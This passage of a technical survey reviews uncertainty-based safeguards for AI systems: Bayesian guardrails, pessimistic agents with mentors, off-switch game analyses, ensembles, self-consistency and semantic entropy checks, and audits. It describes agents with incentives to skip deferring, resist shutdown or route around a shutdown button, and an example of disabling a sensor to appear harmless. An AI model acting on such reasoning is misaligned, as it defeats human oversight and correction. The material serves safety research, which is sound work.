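In the earlier example, theory B had 5% of the posterior. A guardrail that draws 20 theories would miss it about one time in three, draw only theory A, and estimate the probability of harm at 0.1%. Lowering $\alpha$ would not help, because changing the cutoff can't add a theory that the guardrail never drew. As the previous section explained, the weights of the sampled theories can't reveal the missing one either.

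Bengio and colleagues note that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. Leaving out a theory with 1% of the posterior weight changes the average estimated probability of harm by at most about one percentage point, but leaving out one theory can lower the maximum estimate from 90% to 0.1%.

These figures assume independent draws, but particles are no longer independent after a filter resamples. If 100 particles are all copies of 20 original draws, the chance that they lack a theory with 5% weight is at least 36%, compared with 0.6% for 100 independent draws. An operator who relied on the particle count would greatly overestimate the protection.

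Resampling can also remove a warning theory that is already in the sample. Suppose one particle in 100 carries it, with 1% of the weight. If the software keeps resampling while new evidence fits all the theories equally well, the sample eventually consists of copies of one original particle, so the warning theory has a 99% chance of disappearing without any evidence against it. The loss is permanent because a theory about how the world works is a constant, like the floor number in the robot example. Resampling only when the effective sample size is low avoids this particular loss.

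### When the true theory is not in the set

More draws don't help if the true theory has a prior of zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen with a coin. Suppose the software considers only two theories, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time or that it does so 40% of the time, and gives each a prior of one half. The coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so

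$$\frac{P(\text{60\% theory} \mid D)}{P(\text{40\% theory} \mid D)} = 1.5^{\,\text{heads}-\text{tails}}.$$

After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the difference between heads and tails is typically around 100. The odds are then about $4\times10^{17}$ to one in favour of a false theory. With further tosses, the belief swings between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other without ever settling.

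Suppose heads means harm, and the guardrail blocks any bet with a probability of harm above 45%. Whenever tails are well ahead, only the 40% theory is probable enough to pass any practical cutoff. Its estimate is below the 45% limit, so the guardrail allows bets that actually do harm half the time. More data made the software more confident even though both theories were wrong.

A related problem is that accurate recordings can't separate the true theory, in which harm is whatever actually hurts people, from one in which harm is whatever the monitoring system records as harm. A low enough cutoff keeps both theories in the set, so if the true theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. If the set contains only the theory about recordings, disabling a sensor looks like a good way to prevent harm.

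### Open problems with the guardrail

The six open problems that Bengio and colleagues list include finding an efficient way to estimate the posterior and a fast way to search for a cautious but plausible theory each time an agent proposes an action. Complete theories of the world will usually be too large to compute with, so the bounds may have to work with partial explanations. Someone also has to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into an event with a probability.

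Another problem is that the researchers expect to estimate the posterior with neural networks, which can be wrong or vulnerable to manipulation. An agent that proposes many actions might learn to find the ones whose risk the network underestimates. The proved bound applies to exact posteriors, so it doesn't cover this case.

They propose amortised inference for the first two problems, training a network in advance so that it can quickly produce theories in proportion to their plausibility. They cite work that has done this for causal diagrams and language models as evidence that the approach is feasible. Their own experiment was too small to need it.

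The remaining problem is excessive caution, because even with a lot of data, some simple theory that fits all of it may predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help, an idea they take from earlier work on a pessimistic agent.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that does without a separate guardrail because it chooses its own actions pessimistically. The agent maintains probabilities for many models of the world, selects the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds $\beta$, and picks the course of action with the best worst-case reward among them. If $\beta$ is 0.95, it ignores only the least probable models, whose probabilities total less than 5%.

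Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and estimates how much reward the mentor would earn. It defers to the mentor if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

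Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor takes the action. The designers don't have to describe the event or know that it is possible.

The proof uses an imaginary twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until some event $E$ happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, both models fit the data equally well, so experience can't lower the twin's weight relative to the true model's. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin stays in the set, and any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action or asks the mentor.

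Let $w$ be the true model's prior probability, and let $c_E$ be the twin's prior divided by $w$. The probability that the agent breaks the precedent is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}.$$

If $w$ is 1% and the twin is a thousandth as probable, keeping this below 5% requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a while first can raise the true model's probability. If it rises to 50%, the minimum $\beta$ drops to 0.999975.

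The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that the agent's models include the true one and that the event is simple enough for the models to detect. The exact agent is impossible to compute except with very simple sets of models. A version that relied on sampling would easily miss the twin. With the 1% prior above, the twin starts with a weight of 0.00001, so 100 draws would miss it 99.9% of the time.

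An agent that avoids every unprecedented outcome would avoid a new cure as readily as a new catastrophe, at least until the mentor had demonstrated the cure. The agent also defers to the mentor less and less over time, so the mentor offers little protection later if the models that predict disaster have dropped out of the set.

### The off-switch game

An agent may also defer because it is unsure what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a robot that tries to serve a person but does not know how much the person values a proposed action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0, and the action is worth $U$, which may be negative.

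An informed and rational person approves only if $U$ is at least zero. The benefit of deferring over the robot's best alternative is therefore

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0),$$

which is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the robot believes an action is worth +10 with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise. If $p$ is at least one half, the benefit of deferring is $10(1-p)$.

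| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Benefit of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

In the original game, asking carries no penalty, so the robot defers even when the benefit is only 0.01. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05, the robot still defers at a confidence of 0.9 but not at 0.999. The threshold is 1 − 0.05/10 = 0.995, which is also what Chow's cost rule gives for an error penalty of 10 and a deferral penalty of 0.05. With this penalty, the off-switch game becomes a confidence-based safeguard in which the agent applies the threshold itself.

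Overconfidence disables this safeguard. If the robot has 0.999 confidence in actions that are good only 70% of the time, it calculates that asking would gain 0.01, which is less than the 0.05 cost of asking, so it doesn't ask. Asking would actually have gained 3 on average, before subtracting that cost. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct.

In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Making it less confident than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

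### When the human can be wrong

A robot also has less reason to defer if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. In the ±10 example, suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth $10(p-\varepsilon)$ and acting is worth $10(2p-1)$, so deferring is better only if

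$$\varepsilon < 1-p.$$

The robot would defer only to a person whose error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of its own. If the robot's confidence is 0.999, the person must be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a similar example with a hotel booking. An assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% confident that the user wants it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable user is worth 40.5. If the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking has the higher expected value.

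An agent can sensibly ignore an unreliable answer if its own beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive partly because designers would not need to specify people's preferences correctly, since the agent would defer anyway. Neth objects that once answers can be misleading, whether the agent defers depends on its prior beliefs about those preferences, and these beliefs are probably as hard to specify as the preferences themselves.

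*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines an agent whose hypotheses don't include the truth. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework that includes the off-switch game. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake reverses a sign in the agent's reward formula. When the error matters, the agent calculates that an action is worth 54 when it is actually worth −50. The agent assigns no probability to the formula being wrong, so an order to shut down doesn't change its estimate.

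Carey compares this with an agent hard-coded to obey a shutdown order. A person who gives this agent the right instructions can get an average value of 0.9, whereas no instructions give a positive average without the hard-coding. But the advantage disappears if the faulty agent can find a route that avoids the shutdown button.

### Private information and repeated decisions

An agent may have good reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational person, if each knows something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The code works on only one version of the operating system, either the old or the new. The assistant knows which version the code works on, but only the user knows which version is running.

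| User's system | Old-system code | New-system code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only on the new system, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old-system code at once and asks only about new-system code, the average rises to 1.75. If it could tell the user which code it has, the user could always choose correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less.

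Repeated decisions cause a different problem. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, consider a game of 100 rounds in which action A is worth −1 and action B is worth +1. The agent proposes A, and the person tells it to shut down. The agent correctly concludes that A is bad, but it stays on because another action might be worth taking. Adding a third reply, "wait", removes the incentive to stay on, since a rational person would then order a shutdown only if no action was worth taking.

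Freedman and Gleave don't consider every such failure dangerous. In their examples, disobedient agents mostly pause or look for more information, and they are unlikely to carry out the action that the person rejected. An assistant that asked permission before picking up each mug would also be nearly useless, so they would accept an agent that asks only when it is uncertain, as long as its uncertainty is calibrated. *The Veto Variable* (2026) states the same condition and adds that the person's decisions have to be rational enough to be informative.

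*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a goal in itself. It gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference first and the assigned task last. No amount of success at the task can then outweigh deference, so the incentive to defer should not shrink as the agent becomes more confident about the task. The paper proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation even if the agent learns each objective with some error, but the limit depends on that error being small.

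### Ensembles whose members agree

Neural networks lack an explicit list of theories, so engineers often use a deep ensemble instead. They train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. If five networks are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are wrong together only 0.001% of the time. If they have all learned the same function, they are all wrong together 10% of the time and never disagree.

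*Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (2019) described "uncertainty collapse", in which a small ensemble happens to agree on inputs far from any training data. The agreement looks like confidence, although no data support it. A small sample of particles can similarly miss a hypothesis by chance. Adding more members to the ensemble could help.

Adding members to an ensemble doesn't help when training leads all of them to the same answer. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that the members of the ensembles it studied had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Counting distinct sets of weights would therefore overstate their variety, just as counting distinct particles does after random motion has moved copies slightly apart.

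Larger models may make the problem worse. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that if each member of an ensemble is an average of many models, disagreement between members disappears as more models go into each average. If the models are independent, averages of 100 vary a tenth as much as single models. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) finds that an ensemble of simplified networks, each with more parameters than its training data require, behaves almost like one larger network. Under realistic conditions, the variance between members does not match any standard measure of uncertainty.

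Collapse does not always occur. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared two kinds of ensemble on images of handwritten digits. The four members of the BatchEnsemble, which share most of their weights to save computation, almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar images. The other ensemble consisted of separately trained networks, which disagreed substantially.

Even real disagreement between models may not identify unfamiliar inputs. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested ensembles of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Disagreement between an ensemble's members was a poor detector of unfamiliar images on all the test sets. The idea that members disagree more on inputs unlike their training data came largely from small, simple examples.

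Engineers can train the members of an ensemble to differ. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) studies classifiers for aerial and satellite images that share one fixed network and differ only in their final layers. With ordinary training, these layers tend to make similar predictions. The proposed training rewards them for agreeing on familiar images and disagreeing on others. This can make an ensemble better at flagging unfamiliar inputs, but because the members were trained to disagree there, their disagreement doesn't show that any of them is correct. Repeated answers from a single language model are even less independent, since they all come from the same weights.

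## What agreement among a model's answers can and cannot show

An operator can ask a language model the same question several times and use the agreement among its answers as a confidence signal. This works with any model, because the operator needs only the answers. If the answers agree, the safeguard accepts the case, and if they differ, it defers. The method can catch errors that change from one attempt to the next, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and the safeguard will then accept it.

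### Self-consistency

Repeated sampling first became popular as a way to raise accuracy. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step procedure. The operator shows the model a few problems solved step by step, so that it reasons before answering. The model then solves the new problem many times, with some randomness in its word choice so that the solutions differ. Software then selects the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

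Taking the most common answer among 40 solutions per problem raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a Google model, on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method relies on correct solutions reaching the same answer and mistaken ones reaching different answers. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that solution, adjusted for length. Accuracy was almost the same, at 74.1%, because the model assigned similar probabilities to nearly all its solutions. The vote count was a better guide to which solutions were right than these probabilities, which barely separated right solutions from wrong ones.

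### Semantic entropy

Votes are easy to count when the answers are numbers. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question and had another language model judge whether one answer implies another. Two answers go in the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in cluster $c$, the semantic entropy is

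$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten the same | 0 |
| Nine and one | 0.33 |
| Five and five | 0.69 |
| All ten different | 2.30 |

A fuller version weights each cluster by the probabilities the model gave to its answers, and it performed about as well as the simple count.

Across 30 combinations of question sets and models from 2023, such as LLaMA 2, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for predicting errors, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping the answers. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's short biographies into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions varied.

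The grouping step can go wrong. One model was asked when a television service launched, and it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The software counted these as different answers, so it reported uncertainty about a fact the model had right.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked which protein a cancer drug targets might name the right variant on one attempt and a similar but wrong one on the next. They say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

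### What five samples detect

Suppose a model gives a particular answer with probability $q$ each time. The chance that $k$ independent samples all give that answer is $q^k$.

| Share of attempts that give the answer | All 5 samples agree on it | All 10 agree | All 20 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

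A safeguard that accepts only unanimous answers will almost always catch a wrong answer that the model gives half the time. If the model gives the wrong answer 95% of the time, the safeguard will accept it in 77% of trials.

Taking 20 samples lowers that figure to 36%, but a correct answer that the model gives 95% of the time would also pass only 36% of the time. With more samples, the operator learns more precisely how often the model gives an answer, which is different from how likely the answer is to be true.

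Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. It always answers 600 correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to 100. On the other 300, it gives a right answer half the time and a particular wrong one half the time. Without a safeguard, its error rate is 25%. With five samples and a unanimity rule, the operator accepts the first 700 questions and about 19 of the other 300, and the selective risk is

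$$\frac{100 + 9.4}{700 + 18.75} \approx 15.2\%.$$

With unlimited samples, the risk is still 100/700, or 14.3%, because more sampling cannot remove the 100 repeated errors. Five samples already provide nearly all the available benefit.

### The audit of a model on users' devices

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, an August 2026 audit by Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, applied the five-sample check to a widely deployed product, the language model that Apple makes available to app developers. The model has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device, typically with no server to moderate its output and no stronger model to take over.

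On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, and its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. About 68% of its answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80. A safeguard that used stated confidence would have accepted almost every answer.

The auditors also asked 110 questions with a false premise, such as what properties something has when it does not exist. Apple's model confidently made up an answer to 69% of them. Three open models of similar size did so on 7% to 26%, though they ran on a hosted service rather than on a device. Yet Apple's model refused 18% of 310 harmless requests to summarise a text, while the other three refused none. Switching on Apple's more permissive setting made no difference to these refusals.

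Pandey and colleagues then checked whether a user could spot the errors. They took 3,019 short answers given with high confidence, of which 2,161 were wrong, and measured 15 features that a user can see, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. A classifier trained on all 15 reached an AUROC of 0.55, and a more flexible one reached 0.57. Both are slightly better than chance but below 0.60, the minimum the auditors had set for a useful filter.

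In the next test, no signal from a single answer worked well on both maths problems and trivia. The best, response length, had an AUROC of 0.68 on maths and 0.51 on trivia. Agreement among five answers reached 0.79 on maths and 0.75 on trivia.

The auditors turned this signal into a safeguard that abstains when the five answers disagree too much, with a threshold tuned on separate questions. On 76 false-premise questions, it cut confident fabrications from 57 (75.0%) to 2 (2.6%). These questions probably suit the method unusually well, because a model has no stored fact to repeat about something that does not exist and is likely to invent a different answer each time.

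The benefit on 103 ordinary factual questions came at a higher price. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| Five-sample check | 24 | 5 | 74 |

Accuracy among the answers given rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but coverage fell to 28.2%, and the user lost 20 correct answers. The 17% error rate among accepted answers is also uncertain because there were only 29 of them, and the Clopper–Pearson method described earlier gives an upper limit of about 33%.

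Generating five answers also takes five times the computation, which uses more of the device's battery. The device can generate them in parallel, so the user waits less than five times as long. An app could reserve the check for questions where a mistake would do serious harm.

The audit covers one model, and the auditors did not log which version of the model or operating system they tested. The comparison of single-answer signals used only trivia and school maths. The results show that users have no visible cue to an error, but not how often users are misled.

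### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement among a model's answers is weaker evidence that they are correct if the model often repeats the same error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The paper called an error self-consistent if the model's default answer was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total.

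In tests on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy separated correct answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. This failure follows largely from the definition, since self-consistent errors show no variation while some correct answers do. But other signals also did worse on self-consistent errors. Probes trained on the model's hidden states and tested on the kind of question they were trained on had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.96 for varying errors and 0.75 to 0.86 for self-consistent ones.

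Self-consistent errors are often specific to one model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Sampling a second model would therefore have produced disagreement on many answers that more samples from the first would only have repeated.

Newer models also repeat their errors. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and three other models on seven sets of tasks, usually sampling ten answers per question. Among questions that produced a false answer, the share whose samples all fell into one cluster by meaning ranged from 39% on ambiguous trivia to 99% on financial summaries. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

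Part of that failure came from grouping answers too crudely. The software put answers in the same cluster when their similarity score passed a threshold. Two summaries of the same document can be very similar while giving different figures, so the clusters hid differences between the samples. A version that used the similarity scores directly, without clusters, raised GPT-5.4's AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on reading amounts from handwritten cheques.

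The figure is much lower when answers must be identical to count as the same. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its false answers on one set of questions. It proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain.

Token probabilities can help when all the answers agree. Pawar and colleagues averaged them over the ten samples. On six of the seven task sets, false answers that all ten samples agreed on typically had higher token uncertainty than correct ones. But depending on the task, 21% to 56% of those false answers had lower token uncertainty than the median correct answer, so they pass both the agreement check and the token-probability check.

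### Whether training narrows the range of answers

Training can change how often a model gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer on 60% of attempts, and further training raises this to 95%. The chance that five samples all give that answer rises from 8% to 77%, although the answer is still wrong.

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers makes a model's answers less varied. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) drew 32 solutions to each problem from models before and after such training. Answer entropy fell and accuracy rose in every comparison.

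| Model after training | Accuracy, before → after | Answer entropy, before → after | Token entropy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 1.30 → 0.66 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| DAPO 32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 1.61 → 0.61 | 0.18 → 0.29 |

Five equally likely answers would produce an entropy of 1.61, and an entropy of 0.61 corresponds to fewer than two. In these two models, token entropy, the uncertainty about each next word, rose while the final answers became more alike, so an operator can't use token entropy to estimate answer entropy, or the reverse. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) also warns that average token entropy is not the entropy of complete solutions.

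The training is meant to concentrate a model's responses on correct answers. It harms a safeguard only if the model also becomes more consistent on questions it gets wrong. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this in two small Qwen models, using 256 responses to each maths problem. Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on problems that the model had almost never solved. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave no correct response to about 17% of the test problems it had previously solved one to four times in 256 attempts.

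They attribute this to how the training algorithm learns. It compares several responses to the same problem, for example eight, and if all eight are wrong, that problem doesn't affect the update. A model that solves a problem 4 times in 256 gets all eight wrong about 88% of the time. Easier problems then determine most of the changes to the model, and those changes can make correct solutions to the hard problem even rarer.

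Wu and colleagues looked for the same loss with far more attempts, up to 16,384 per question on some tasks. Out of about 3,400 questions, a second version of ProRL solved 48 that the original model never had, but lost 175 that the original could solve. Two 14-billion-parameter models had much smaller net losses. Each lost 23 questions, while one gained 8 and the other 16. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) suggests that falling entropy may contribute to such losses. According to *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it is still disputed whether this training teaches new reasoning or mainly sharpens existing ability.

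Training on people's preferences can narrow answers too, though the effect depends on the method. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked models questions about common misconceptions and counted how often all ten answers to a question formed a single cluster. The rate was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3 14B and 28.5% for the version trained as an assistant. It was 0.5% for Tülu 3, an assistant trained with a different method, and 1.0% for Mistral 7B.

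In Liu's main test, on 790 questions, all of the model's answers to a question fell into a single cluster 40% of the time when software compared their wording and 79% of the time when it compared their meaning. More randomness hardly helped, since even a high setting left 38% of questions with a single cluster by wording. Semantic entropy is always zero on single-cluster questions, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5, no better than chance. An operator who has tested an agreement threshold on one version of a model needs to test it again after any further training.

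### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

Five samples would be unnecessary if a model could learn to report its chance of being right. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) examines what models learn when trained to do this. The researchers trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, then tested each model on topics left out of its training.

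The study defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gives to the correct option. It defined output consistency as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. This is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. A confidence report that follows accuracy would be near zero on this question, while one that follows consistency would be high.

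Before training, the numerical confidence that the models stated had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, confidence estimates from a probe had a correlation of 0.73. The two figures are not fully comparable because the confidence was obtained differently, but the improvement appeared in every model and on every set of questions.

On medical questions from new topics, the confidence of Qwen3.5 9B correlated more closely with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was much too high on many questions where the model reliably picked a wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the expected accuracy of a random guess among four options, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

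Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems. When models trained on arithmetic received questions on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency instead. Individual questions showed the same pattern, with confidence closer to accuracy when a question resembled the training material and closer to consistency when it did not.

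Yax and colleagues infer that the models learned both how well they do on familiar kinds of question and how concentrated their answers are. The first took longer to learn and did not carry over to other subjects, while the models learned the second early and could apply it to any subject. Consistency may be the best evidence of correctness that a model has on unfamiliar questions, but a model can repeat a false answer it learned in training as consistently as a true one.

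For Apple's model, agreement among five samples provided a signal that its stated confidence did not. Training of this kind might provide much of that signal in a single run, with a fraction of the compute. But on unfamiliar topics, the trained confidence would miss many of the same errors that the five samples miss. An operator who required both high trained confidence and five matching answers would partly be counting the same evidence twice.

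The models had at most about 14 billion parameters, ran in compressed form and answered without reasoning first. Larger models that reason could behave differently. The difference between the two correlations on medical questions is also modest, because consistent answers are correct on most questions.

### How far the comparison with particle filters goes

In self-consistency and the counting version of semantic entropy, every answer is an independent draw from the model's own distribution and has the same weight. Five answers therefore always have an effective sample size of five, even when they are identical. A particle filter can also end up with particles that are all copies of one hypothesis, but for a different reason. Weight collapse requires unequal weights and sample impoverishment requires resampling, and these two methods use neither.

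The remedies also differ. In the high-dimensional examples described earlier, a collapsed sample is much narrower than the posterior it is meant to represent, and enough extra particles would restore the missing spread. When a language model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, five matching answers already represent its distribution fairly well. The error is in the distribution itself, so sampling more answers would only confirm that the model favors the wrong one.

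A closer parallel is the fair coin in the previous section, where the software allowed for only two theories, both false, and assigned near-certainty to one of them. Its calculations were exact, but they started from a wrong assumption. A language model's repeated error likewise comes from what the model learned during training, before any answer is sampled.

Both kinds of sample can also miss something by chance, and taking more samples fixes this. But if a model gives the correct answer 5% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the operator would still have to recognise the correct answer when the wrong one outnumbers it by about 19 to 1.

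### Particle-based decoding

Some systems run a particle filter on a language model's text, and their weights can literally collapse. *Rollout Roulette* (2025) applied the standard algorithm to step-by-step reasoning. Each particle is a partial solution to the same problem. The language model adds a step to each one, and a second model, the process reward model, scores how promising the result is. The software then turns the scores into weights and resamples the particles.

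Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* that this often goes wrong early. The first steps of a solution contain little evidence about whether it will succeed, but the reward model tended to score them too highly. This made the weights very uneven, and resampling removed solutions that might have turned out to be correct. This is premature exploitation, in which the search commits to a few solutions before there is enough evidence to choose between them. Runs with a higher effective sample size tended to be more accurate.

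Their remedy flattens the weights when the sample loses variety. If particle $i$ has score $r_i$, its weight is proportional to $\exp(r_i/\theta)$, where $\theta$ is a temperature. At step $t$ of at most $T$ steps, with $n$ particles,

$$\theta = \frac{n}{\mathrm{ESS}}\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right).$$

The software applies this formula only in the first half of the steps, and only when the ESS is at most half of $n$, so the temperature is never below 1. Suppose four partial solutions have scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the first gets 81% of the weight and the ESS is 1.5. At the start of a run, the formula gives a temperature of about 2.7, which reduces the first solution's share to 47% and makes the other three more likely to survive until there is better evidence.

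Optionally, the model can write a trial next step for each particle. The software multiplies the particle's weight by the score of that step, then discards the step. This favours partial solutions with promising next steps but requires extra computation.

On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, Qwen3 1.7B scored 26.6% with the standard filter and 38.9% with flattened weights, a gain of about four problems out of 30. Each solution could use up to 12,000 tokens. With a limit of 4,000, the standard filter did slightly better, at 20.0% against 18.9%. The two methods were nearly equal on easy school maths. Giannone and colleagues report that the advantage of flattening shrinks as the number of particles grows.

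They also note that the method can reduce the harm from overconfident scores but can't correct a reward model that is consistently wrong. If the reward model prefers a mistaken approach at every step, flatter weights only make that approach take over later. The higher ESS doesn't indicate whether this is happening, because flattening the weights raises it whether or not the scores are right.

Agreement among the finished solutions is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 32 particles end with the same answer, they may all descend from one partial solution that the filter copied early on, and so share any mistake in it. An operator who wants to use agreement as a confidence signal should count answers from separate runs.

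## Checks that do not rely on the model's confidence

An error that a model repeats with high confidence can pass every check built from the model's own answers. Detecting it requires information from outside the model, such as a person's verdict or a later measurement. An operator can also decide which actions need approval based on how much damage a mistake would do, regardless of the model's confidence.

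### Auditing accepted cases

The simplest check is to draw accepted cases at random and have someone verify them. In the 1,000-request example, system A accepted 750 requests with 30 errors, and system B accepted 940 with 180. On average, an audit of 50 accepted cases finds 2 errors in system A and about 10 in system B. If the operator investigates whenever an audit finds five or more errors, it will investigate system B about 98% of the time and system A about 4%.

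Judging systems only by their deferred cases, which people already review, can favor a system with a higher error rate on the cases it accepts. Of system A's 250 deferred cases, 170 are wrong (68%), compared with 20 of system B's 60 (33%). System B looks better on this measure, but its error rate on accepted cases is nearly five times system A's.

Auditors need a reference to check answers against, because Pandey and colleagues found that the visible features of a confident answer barely reveal whether it is wrong.

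Audits can also control the threshold. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, describe a method that reviews every case below the threshold and a random share $\gamma$ of the accepted ones. The operator chooses $\alpha$, the share of the system's errors that may escape review. Each time a reviewer finds an error, the software changes the threshold by a step size $\eta$ multiplied by

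$$\Delta = \begin{cases} -\alpha & \text{if the case was below the threshold,}\\[4pt] \dfrac{1-\gamma-\alpha}{\gamma} & \text{if the system had accepted it.}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ at 10% and $\gamma$ at 5%, an error among the deferred cases lowers the threshold by $0.1\eta$, and one among the accepted cases raises it by $17\eta$. The increase is so large because each error found in a spot check represents about 20 accepted errors.

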